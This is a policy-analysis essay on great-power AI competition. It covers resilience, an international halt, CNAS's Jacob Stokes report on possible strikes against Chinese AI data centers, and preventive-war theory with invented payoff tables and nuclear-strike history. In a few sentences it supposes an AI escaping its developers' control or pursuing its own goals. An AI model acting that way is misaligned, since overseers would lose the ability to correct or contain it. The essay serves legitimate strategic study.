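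RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026) takes its name from nuclear strategy, in which a country that could ride out a nuclear attack did not have to respond at once. In the 1950s, both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would disarm them. By the late 1960s, their arsenals were much more likely to survive such an attack, so leaders in a crisis had more time and could make some mistakes without disaster. Frelinger and Mueller hope for a similar change in AI, where a government that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would feel less pressure to prevent it by force. They compare the AI transition to shooting rapids rather than rowing in a regatta, because the boat has to stay upright in unmapped water.

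They use "AGI" loosely, for AI that matches or exceeds humans at a fairly wide range of tasks and can do much of the work of improving itself. They do not assume that reaching AGI would make one country dominant. Another RAND publication goes further, arguing that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that was slower to develop advanced AI pull ahead later.

Their nuclear comparison supports Rideout only if the lead stays limited. Many Cold War strategists thought protecting missiles was stabilising because it preserved each side's ability to retaliate. They worried much more about a shield over one side's cities, since that side might then attack without fearing retaliation. A hardened data center resembles a protected missile if AI is one source of military strength among several. If the data center houses a project that could soon disarm every rival, it is more like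 the shield, and hardening it would alarm those rivals. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review, similarly objects that Beijing could interpret American resilience measures as preparations to break out towards a monopoly.

Another question in the review is whether resilience would help if AI improved itself so fast that nobody could catch up. Rideout is convincing only for slower futures, which may be more likely, and in many of them better defences and quicker countermeasures would be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly reply that a strategy against domination should cover the case in which domination is possible. Rideout also does little about loss of control, because it does not try to change the pace of development. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes adding mutual restraint and assurance to resilience.

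### A verified international halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, want governments to stop its development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Governments might regulate lightly, much as they do now. The United States might run a national project to develop advanced AI first and control its development everywhere. Countries might slow each other down under a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, which is similar to MAIM. Or they might build an "Off Switch" and later use it to halt development.

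Barnett and Scher favor the last of these and think the other three carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They use "off switch" to mean the technical means, laws and institutions that governments would need to restrict dangerous AI internationally. States could build it before they agreed that it was time to stop. A draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 shows what the halt might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train models, track AI chips and ban research towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. The researchers admit that the political will does not yet exist.

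The halt would address the danger that Rideout does not resolve. It would apply to every country's project, so it would protect against careless developers as well as hostile ones. Sabotage might also stop a careless developer for a time, but only if a rival noticed the danger and was willing to act.

A halt would be much harder to start than a policy of resilience, which one country can adopt alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also put cooperation first, say states could begin with narrower agreements on safety tests, monitoring and preventing misuse. They take some encouragement from Cold War cooperation between rivals. But they accept that an agreement not to build AGI would need very strong enforcement, perhaps even for quite small violations, and that few people have proposed concrete ways to provide it. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

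Sanctions might not restrain a superpower that believed a secret project would soon make it too powerful for others to constrain. The other parties would then have to consider sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. But those parties would at least be enforcing a limit the violator had accepted, and they could act on inspectors' findings instead of one government's guess about activity in a foreign laboratory.

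## The case for keeping strikes as a national option

A government could also prepare to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project purely to avoid falling behind, with no agreed rules and no limits on its own work. Jacob Stokes considers this option for the United States in *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on August 27, 2026. Stokes is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS, a Washington think tank. His report covers much more than strikes, but its discussion of strikes drew most of the attention.

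In his May 2025 talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, said that people in war colleges and Silicon Valley were already proposing to bomb data centers. He called this irresponsible and warned that the idea was "taking hold in capitals around the world". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three beliefs behind the American race with China, which spread in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who accepts all three beliefs will find it hard to rule out a strike on a rival that seems about to build AGI first.

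### What Stokes proposes

Stokes accepts rather less of it. He makes no forecast of whether or when AGI will arrive. He supposes that it is imminent or already exists, and asks how the United States and China would then compete. He divides the contest into four phases:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One of them is on the cusp of it.
3. One has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

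The United States leads China by some months, but Stokes thinks China could make a "surprise technological breakthrough", perhaps through its strength in robotics. According to the South China Morning Post, he wants Washington to examine diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military ways to keep China from reaching AGI first. Military strikes could come in the second phase, before China had AGI, or in the third.

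Stokes recommends setting up diplomatic channels with allies and China, and making sure that AGI is on the agenda. In a commentary listed in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), he and his colleague Daniel Remler had also urged Trump to discuss military AI with Xi. They thought the two governments could agree on measures to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on new weapons.

The espionage option is to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI. According to the South China Morning Post, Stokes considers this justified by China's alleged theft of American technology, though he notes that for decades US intelligence agencies have not been organised to gather technological secrets. Theft would let the United States catch up without destroying anything, so a government worried only about falling behind should prefer it to sabotage. It would be a poor response to the danger of losing control of AGI,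 because two countries would then be running the same dangerous system.

Sabotage comes next, and Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as listing both "physical infiltration" and cyberattack. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article, Stokes thinks cyberattacks might draw a milder response because states already treat them to some extent as normal practice below the threshold of war. That is true of cyberattacks in general, but it is less clear that a government would see an attack on its most important technological project that way.

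Stokes puts bombing last, and TechRadar quotes him as calling it "the most dangerous" option, with the greatest risk of escalation. The South China Morning Post reports that he wants agencies to work out which facilities to attack and which weapons to use, while weighing the risk of a general war.

Two of Stokes's own arguments make a strike harder to justify. First, he argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. Its owner would have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence without spending too much, which Stokes thinks could sometimes prove unworkable. A strike would therefore risk war with a nuclear power to prevent an advantage that might never materialise. Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger reason to contemplate sabotage, because they think superintelligence could give one state a strategic monopoly. Second, Stokes doubts that AGI guides Chinese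 developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, although he sees it rising among Beijing's priorities.

The second is that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unseen. An American president might then never know that China was close to AGI. Stokes recommends tracking the resources that go into AGI and the performance of leading systems. This would help with a slow Chinese advance, but much less with a surprise breakthrough, which is the case in which he thinks a strike might be considered.

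### Planning before a crisis

Stokes's formal recommendation is milder than the options he lists. He wants the government to run an exercise in which officials work out at what point, and by what means, they might try to keep China from getting AGI. The participants could conclude that a strike would never be worth the risk.

He went somewhat further at an online event on September 3. According to the South China Morning Post article that ludditus quotes in *Quick Luddite Notes*, he said agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this with the early nuclear age, when officials had to learn how the weapons worked before they could decide on policy.

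In the RAND exercises, many players were ready to sabotage a Chinese AI system without reliable intelligence about it. This offers some support for planning ahead, because a government that had already decided what evidence it would need might be less likely to attack on a guess. In 2022, agencies convened by President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, held a broader planning exercise on how an AI arms race with China might go, including trade wars and actual war, according to a press account quoted in Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*.

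But preparing for a strike would take more than an exercise in Washington. Agencies would need to map Chinese data centers and gain access to Chinese networks, perhaps years in advance. If China discovered this work, it could not reliably tell whether the United States was gathering intelligence or getting ready to attack.

### What the press made of it

Some coverage made Stokes sound more certain than he is. Wilkins and TechRadar both report that he treats AGI as inevitable, although he only assumes it for the sake of the analysis. Wilkins presents one of his sentences as saying that a country that had fallen behind *could* try to sabotage the leader's systems. TechRadar introduces the same sentence as what the United States *should* do, which turns a list of possibilities into a recommendation.

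The simplified version of the proposal even reached the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards. An AI-generated entry there, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the proposal as "widely criticized as reckless", though the OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a non-profit in Washington, called the idea "the height of recklessness". He objected that the strikes would be based on how China might or might not use its data centers in future, and warned that they could start a war between two nuclear powers. His criticism holds even on a careful reading of Stokes, who includes attacks before China has AGI among the options. Stokes asked the government to treat bombing as something it might one day choose, though he did not call for bombing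 China now.

Another CNAS commentary, from the previous December, was more cautious (CNAS, 2025). It mentioned "military preemption" among the more extreme ideas about AGI and recommended starting from humility, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do.

### Disruption alongside an American project

Stokes would keep strikes in reserve in case China surprises the United States. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, gives disruption a larger role. It proposes combining an American project to build superintelligence with operations that disrupt rivals' projects.

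If security at American laboratories is too weak to keep out Chinese spies and saboteurs, defence alone may not protect an American lead, so there is a practical case for also slowing China down to gain time. That time could be used to make the American system safer, so people worried about loss of control might support the plan too.

Hendrycks and colleagues already expect that an American crash programme for superintelligence would give China strong reason to attack it. If the United States also attacked the projects with which China might hope to keep up, Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that it was seeking permanent dominance, whatever the Americans said about safety. These attacks would make China more determined to attack in return, so they would have to disrupt China's projects very effectively.

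### The reaction in China

Chinese media took Stokes's report as a threat. In *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, the state newspaper Global Times calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warns that the global digital order will collapse once governments can label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. By contrast, it considers open international cooperation on AI more urgent than ever.

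The newspaper stresses that Stokes used to work at the White House and that Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, later coordinated American policy in the Indo-Pacific there. It warns that extreme ideas could pass through this "revolving door" into official policy. CNAS (2025) states that it takes no institutional positions and that its publications reflect only their authors' views. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the report as American policy, but it would hardly reassure a Chinese planner, who has to consider what former officials might do if they returned to government.

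Global Times also accuses the report of suggesting a "preemptive strike". "Preventive" would be more accurate and would strengthen the Chinese complaint, because preventive strikes are harder to defend legally than preemptive ones.

*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), objects that a technology that does not yet exist has become a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure, and says this pushes technological competition towards open war. The phrase "reckless in the extreme" in its headline appears to be a translation of Hartung's.

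Both articles are commentary or news, and neither commits the Chinese government to a response. Global Times says that China "will not let this fantasy succeed" but doesn't threaten any particular retaliation or discuss whether China might sabotage an American project that seemed close to AGI. Its reply is therefore much better evidence of how provocative such proposals sound in China than of what Chinese leaders would do.

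American analysts can be just as firm about attacks on their own companies. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, urges the US government to treat an attack on the assets of critical US companies as an attack on the United States. It recommends keeping the list of companies vague and responding to the first test of the policy "with decisive force". If Beijing adopted the same policy, even a cyberattack on a Chinese AI company might count as an attack on China. The limited response to cyber sabotage that Stokes hopes for would then seem much less likely.

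### Why a one-sided option differs from MAIM

MAIM is supposed to restrain everyone. The United States would threaten a Chinese bid for dominance, but it would also leave its own projects open to Chinese sabotage and hold back from the most dangerous research. Delaney points out that the logic of MAIM applies to any pair of rivals, so it would also apply if the United States fell behind China.

TechRadar asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centers to protect itself. Supporters of MAIM expect China to threaten American projects and consider such threats part of what keeps the peace. The question is harder to answer for someone who wants only the United States to have the option of striking. If a country is justified in attacking because its rival is about to reach AGI first, China has the better claim for now, because the United States is ahead.

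MAIM would also give a rival more reason to hold back. China could avoid sabotage by staying away from an intelligence recursion, and it could expect the United States to do the same. If the United States instead reserved strikes for itself and kept racing, Chinese restraint would only protect the American lead, and China would have more reason to hide, protect or speed up its projects. It might also see American preparations as the start of a first strike, meant to disable its AI before it could catch up, and consider striking first.

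A strike can also enforce a rule that binds everyone. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce an international ban on training very powerful AI. The ban would have covered American companies too. Such a strike could still start a war, but a country could avoid being struck by keeping to the same limit as everyone else.

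Stokes could reply that governments have to plan for rivals who refuse any limit. He expects policymakers to have to manage competition and cooperation at the same time. MAIM also needs states that can carry out sabotage, and the same hackers and missiles could serve either MAIM or a national strike option. A rival would have to judge which policy it faced from what the United States said about when it would use them, and from whether it accepted any limit on its own AI.

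## Why the leading state is most exposed before it arrives

A state close to superintelligence would alarm its rivals long before the technology could protect it. Its data centers and power supply would remain as easy to attack as before until the state had turned its AI into weapons or defenses. The theory of preventive war explains why a rival might attack during that period and what it would have to believe to do so.

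### How a shift in power can cause war

War harms both sides, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to. One of his answers is the commitment problem: a rising state cannot guarantee that it will keep the terms it offers.

In Fearon's model, two states divide something of value in every period. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or starts a war that settles the matter for good. Both know everything relevant, including that the rising state will be more likely to win a war after the first period. Fearon proves that the declining state will fight at once, whatever the other offers, if

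δp₂ − p₁ > w(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and w is the declining state's cost of war. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the states value the next period compared with this one. In the first period, the rising state can give up at most everything at stake in that period. If the declining state expects to lose much more than that later, no offer is good enough. When δ is close to 1, the right-hand side is close to zero, so states that care a great deal about the future may fight over a fairly small shift.

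This can happen even if neither state is greedy or mistaken. As Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* explains, the two would still reach a settlement after the shift. The declining state fights because that settlement would be so bad for it.

Robert Powell generalised the result in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). His states also have complete information and bargain repeatedly. Fighting destroys part of what they are bargaining over, so they save that part by keeping the peace. Powell proves that bargaining breaks down if one state's power will grow by more than this saving before the next round. If the same growth is spread over many rounds, the states can adjust their terms a little each time, and no single step is worth a war.

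### Power that rivals cannot see

Fearon and Powell treat the shift in power as something that happens on its own, as when one country's economy outgrows another's. But a government can decide whether to build or permit an AI project. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model shifts that a state chooses. One state decides whether to invest in weapons that would make it much stronger later, and its rival decides whether to attack before those weapons are ready.

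They prove that peace prevails if the rival can see the investment perfectly. The first state knows that a large and rapid build-up would provoke an attack, so it doesn't start one. This result supports the case for MAIM, whose proponents also expect the threat of attack to keep a state from starting.

War is more likely when a rival might not detect that a state is arming. The state may then try to arm in secret and present its new strength as an accomplished fact. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence, which is how Debs and Monteiro explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely any given preventive war is to hit a state that is not arming, because the threat deters most states from arming. If this holds for AI, better methods of sabotage would strengthen deterrence but would also make any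 given act of sabotage more likely to be a mistake.

AI projects fall between the two cases. A satellite can photograph a large data center but cannot show what the developers are training there.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that the present situation is worth 50 to the rival and life under the leader's dominance would be worth 10, so the rival would lose 40 if the leader became dominant. The rival can attack the leader's AI project, and the attack works with probability 0.6. If it works, the rival keeps its 50, and if it fails, the project continues as before. Either way, attacking sets the rival back by c, which includes likely retaliation and the risk of a wider war. The rival believes with probability q that the project will bring dominance if left alone.

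A rival that waits can expect 50 − 40q. An attack removes the danger 60 per cent of the time, so it is worthwhile when

0.6 × q × 40 > c

If the rival would lose 20 by bombing and 6 by covert sabotage, q must exceed 0.83 to justify bombing but only 0.25 to justify sabotage. The rival would have to be fairly sure of the danger before bombing, but it might sabotage a project that it expected to fail.

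The left-hand side cannot exceed 24 even if the rival is certain, so an attack with an expected loss above 24 never makes sense. Suppose the rival counts nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. A 2.5 per cent chance of nuclear war would then be an expected loss of 25, enough to rule out the attack. A leader could therefore protect itself by threatening nuclear retaliation, provided its rival took the threat even slightly seriously.

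The example also favors covert sabotage by assuming that hackers are as likely to succeed as bombers. If covert sabotage worked only one time in five, q would have to exceed 0.75, and sabotage of this kind would be much less attractive.

### The exposure window

The leader's exposure window is the period when its project is threatening enough to attack and still weak enough to stop. The table follows an invented project through four stages, using the same penalties as before, 20 for bombing and 6 for sabotage.

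| Stage of the project | Rival's belief (q) | Chance that an attack works | Expected gain from attacking | Attacks worth their cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.4 | None |
| Rapid progress | 0.40 | 0.60 | 9.6 | Covert sabotage |
| Close to dominance | 0.90 | 0.60 | 21.6 | Covert sabotage and bombing |
| After dominance | 1.00 | 0.05 | 2.0 | None |

The leading state is most exposed to attack just before it becomes dominant, because its rival is then almost sure of the danger and the leader's new power cannot yet protect its AI project. Earlier, an attack would probably succeed, but the rival has little reason to think it necessary. Once the leader is dominant, the rival is certain of the danger but can no longer do much about it.

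Covert sabotage becomes worthwhile well before bombing does. A rival might therefore sabotage the project for some time before considering an open strike, which it would do when it had the least time left to check its evidence.

A rival also has good reasons to wait. The project might fail on its own, and better evidence would make a mistake less likely. But waiting is safe only if the rival knows roughly when it will lose the chance to stop the project. If an intelligence recursion could make a project unstoppable within months, a nervous government might act earlier than the table suggests. Hardening could have the same effect, since a rival that sees the leader digging a bunker knows its attack will soon be less likely to work.

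The leading state could remain open to attack even after it builds AGI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller assumes that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. If he is right, the leader could be vulnerable for much of that time, unless recursive self-improvement were very fast or the AI quickly produced a decisive weapon.

### If the advance is gradual, hidden or quickly copied

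Suppose the rival loses 5 at a time to the leader's progress instead of 40 at once. Attacking any one step would gain the rival at most 3, too little to justify even covert sabotage. This is a small example of Powell's point about speed. However, a rival that can see where the steps are leading will consider the total loss. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that if states can tell early on that a project will end in a decisive military advantage, they have time to interfere with it.

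A slow advance also prolongs the period of doubt. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection that a long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is the danger because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. In the example, covert sabotage is tempting and bombing is not when q is between 0.25 and 0.83, so Kreps has reason to worry about a project that stays in that range for years. But her remedy depends more on transparency than on speed. A fast race in secret could leave rivals with poor information and no time to improve it.

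If the leader hides its work, the rival has to act on suspicion. A government that saw a one-in-three chance that a particular data center was being used in a bid for dominance would have reason to sabotage it at a cost of 6, though it would be wrong two times out of three. Hiding the dangerous projects makes harmless ones look more suspicious. To avoid this, the leader would have to show which sites were harmless, perhaps by letting inspectors in.

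A rival that can copy the leader's technology quickly has little motive to attack. If it expected to catch up within a year, falling behind temporarily might leave it with 40 instead of 10. It would then have only 10 to lose, and an attack could gain it at most 6, no more than it would lose by carrying out covert sabotage. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting Americans reach AGI first because it expected to make better use of the technology.

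Katzke and Futerman point out that rivals may keep pace with an American project by stealing from it, and may attack it if theft fails. A leader that kept out foreign spies would therefore probably become more exposed to sabotage and bombing.

### What would make a preventive attack likely

Two RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, apply the theory to AI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from a version of the study. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Each variable has a rough counterpart in the example:

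- **The expected shift in power.** A large, fast and lasting shift makes attack more likely. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders may feel they have time to catch up. In the example, this is the loss of 40 and the rival's belief q.
- **The effectiveness of preventive action.** This is the 0.6. If AGI requires very large data centers, dispersing them, hardening them and building spare capacity would make an attack less likely to stop the work.
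- **The cost of preventive action.** This is c, and the risk of a general war matters most here.
- **How inevitable conflict seems.** A rival may expect the leader either to attack it or to make excessive demands once it is stronger. This affects the value of 10 that the rival puts on life under the leader's dominance.

Two governments might react differently to the same project because of the fourth variable. A state that expected the leader to be tolerable might value life under its dominance at 35. An attack would then gain that state at most 9, so bombing would never be worthwhile, and covert sabotage would be worthwhile only if q exceeded 0.67. This may be one reason American allies worry less than China about an American lead.

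Burdette and Demelash think leaders might gamble on an attack if they expected AGI to leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction. The leaders would also have to believe they could prevent this by force without starting a general war that could destroy them anyway. It is hard to believe both about a nuclear-armed state, which fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely in absolute terms. But that conclusion is less reassuring about covert sabotage, which a rival might attempt on much weaker beliefs.

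An earlier version of the study analysed three scenarios and concluded that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks. If so, the leading state would be most exposed before it reached AGI, and the second-place state would be most exposed afterwards.

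Suppose the leader has AGI and values its monopoly at 90 and parity at 50, so it would lose 40 if its rival caught up. Its AI might help it find targets and blunt retaliation. By the formula, if an attack then had a 90 per cent chance of working and reduced the leader's payoff by 10, the leader would have reason to strike once it thought its rival more than 28 per cent likely to catch up. The rival can make the same calculation, and if it expects to be attacked once the leader has AGI, it has another reason to attack first.

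### Why the beliefs behind a race make it dangerous

Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of the University of Oxford, accept the premises of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, but argue that those premises are reasons not to race. They say a race makes sense only if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. But a Chinese government that understood this would have good reason to attack an American project.

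Katzke and Futerman identify three ways in which the United States might race without a significant risk of great-power war:

1. Its nuclear-armed rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have nobody to beat.
2. It might mislead them about its progress. This would be difficult, because they could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers.
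3. China might think its own chances of winning were good enough that it need not risk an attack. This would require a dangerously close race, so the United States could not spend part of its lead on making the system safe.

The third way is a serious problem for advocates of racing. Many of them want a comfortable American lead to allow time for safety work, but such a lead would also leave China with the least hope of catching up peacefully.

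The first way is less of a contradiction than Katzke and Futerman suggest. A government might race because it wanted dominance for its own sake, or because it expected its rivals to understand the stakes later. Katzke and Futerman rule out the desire for dominance by assuming that states mainly seek security, which is a fair assumption when answering people who defend the race as self-protection.

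The race would be dangerous even if it didn't lead to war. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave researchers little time to work out how to control it. If they did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could become too powerful for American democracy to restrain.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches these payoffs only if each pair lists the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

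That encouraging result depends on their low estimate of what a state gains by winning alone. Anyone who expects to control superintelligence safely would put the value of winning far above 2. If it exceeded 10, each state would want to race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman also concede that an American government would go ahead if it were 90 per cent confident of controlling superintelligence and saw a 20 per cent chance that China would otherwise build it. A RAND model of the race similarly suggests that states will keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks.

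An unrelated crisis could make the danger worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on Katzke and Futerman, warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate to war. Once a war had begun, attacking an AI project would bring a rival less additional harm than in peacetime, so the rival could attack at a lower q than the example requires.

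### Whether AGI would end nuclear deterrence

All this assumes that AGI would cause a large shift in power. Fearon, who explained thirty years earlier why such a shift can lead to war, doubts that AGI will cause one between nuclear powers. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI, a term he uses for everything from current AI to superintelligence, is unlikely to let a state escape the threat of nuclear retaliation.

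North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where size and strength largely decide the result, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger one. On this view, even explosive economic growth would give an AGI power little ability to conquer a nuclear rival.

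To change this, the AGI power would need either a first strike that reliably disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack. A disarming strike would have to destroy or disable submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse under real conditions, against an enemy using decoys. The defence would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably, as well as weapons that don't arrive by missile at all. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

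Fearon also objects to arguments that AGI could have any power the laws of physics allow. If governments took such arguments seriously, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere. Racing to build AGI would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

Fearon makes a strong case that a leading state could not be confident of disarming a nuclear rival, but his argument is weaker as a prediction that rivals would stay calm. AGI might make a first strike more likely to succeed without making it reliable, and Fearon accepts that this could increase the danger in an intense crisis. He also accepts that early use of AGI might help a state seize territory in some places, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could matter. He largely sets aside the possibility of an AI that could manipulate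 people on a huge scale, which he considers fanciful.

Fearon also leaves out loss of control, saying he has no considered view on AIs that pursue their own goals. A government that feared an American AI would escape its developers' control might sabotage it even if nuclear deterrence were completely secure. In the example, q would then have to include the chance of either disaster.

### Whether leaders would believe in a decisive advantage

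Whether a rival attacks preventively depends on what its leaders believe about AGI, even if they are wrong. Mueller says these beliefs matter more than how fast AGI is really approaching or what it would do. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI is unlikely to bring decisive victories, and that preventive conflict over it should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers share this view.

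Governments may overestimate the advantage of reaching AGI first. Fearon observes that policy discussions of AGI routinely begin by comparing it to the nuclear revolution. According to MIT OpenCourseWare course notes on the causes of war, real advantages in moving first are very rare, but states often think they see large ones. The same mistake about AI could make a leader attack over a lead that would have faded. In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would favor the first mover wanted a more aggressive response.

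Delaney thinks China will track American AI closely and competently, but he notes that a larger share of influential people there than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models will scale to superintelligence. As long as they doubt it, q remains low and American projects are fairly safe from attack.

But these doubts could disappear quickly. If Chinese leaders became convinced only when an American recursion was visibly under way, q might rise from 0.1 to 0.9 within weeks. Bombing would then become worthwhile at almost the same time as covert sabotage, and China would have little chance to try sabotage first and see whether Washington stopped. A government that took the threat seriously earlier would be more likely to start with sabotage that both sides might survive.

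Clark asks whether experts should tell policymakers how powerful AI may become, since governments that believe it are more likely to launch a preventive attack. Saying nothing would leave governments unprepared and might only delay their alarm until a worse moment.

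## Whether leaders would strike

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a foreign project close to superintelligence. Several have faced a similar decision about a foreign nuclear programme, in which a rival seemed likely to become much stronger and force might still prevent it. Researchers have also begun to run exercises in which officials and analysts act out AI crises.

### Attacks and near-attacks since 1941

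The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began studying the nuclear cases in 2007, after Israel bombed a reactor in Syria. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) describes a dataset of every attack since 1941 and every known case in which a government seriously considered attacking but held back. Fuhrmann and Kreps count a state's use of force against facilities related to a nuclear weapons programme as an attack if the aim was to delay the bomb.

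Near-attacks are needed to compare governments that attack with those that only consider it. But the list is surely incomplete, because plans come to light when archives open or officials write memoirs, and some never do. The dataset also leaves out governments that never started a weapons programme because they feared an attack, although these would be the clearest successes for deterrence.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq in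 1981 and on Syria in 2007.

Governments have considered attacking much more often than they have done so in peacetime. Apart from American and Soviet plans against China, Fuhrmann's near-attacks include these:

| Period | Government that considered attacking | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel's Dimona site | Egypt had plans to destroy it during that year's crisis, possibly with Soviet help |
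| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | Moscow asked Washington for help, and Washington did not agree |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | Indira Gandhi approved a raid, but India called it off at the last minute |
| 1984 | Pakistan | Indian nuclear sites | Pakistan did not attack |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | The two countries reached a temporary agreement instead |

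William Perry, the US defence secretary in 1994, later said that his government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Officials can evidently be serious about an attack and still welcome a way to avoid it.

### What made an attack more likely

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) used the cases from 1941 to 2000 to test what leads a state to attack another's nuclear program or consider doing so. Three things made this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state seeking the bomb, and widely differing foreign policy interests.

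In Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical model, violent conflict has an estimated coefficient of 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers obtained the same result when they reran the original data and code, according to a replication record. That confirms the calculation but does not test the choice of cases.

The reason for the effect is less certain. Fuhrmann and Kreps think past violence makes a government fear that its rival would use the bomb to settle old disputes. Another possible reason is that a state already at war adds little risk by bombing another target. Since most of the attacks came during wars, both explanations are probably partly right. The difference matters for AI because fear could lead to an attack in peacetime, while the low added risk applies only once a war has begun.

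Governments are more likely to strike an autocracy because they expect an autocrat to be reckless. Fuhrmann and Kreps think such worries tend to be overblown, but policymakers act on them anyway. In Fuhrmann's survey, every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, though several democracies considered building the bomb or built it.

In the abstract of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps challenge the view that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. They conclude that states will accept significant consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them.

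Fuhrmann's own case histories give a somewhat different picture. He writes that the United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean sites partly because the military consequences seemed too severe, and that Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta. In 2007 Israel's prime minister asked George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush was sure the air force could do it, but he expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. He refused, and Israel bombed the reactor.

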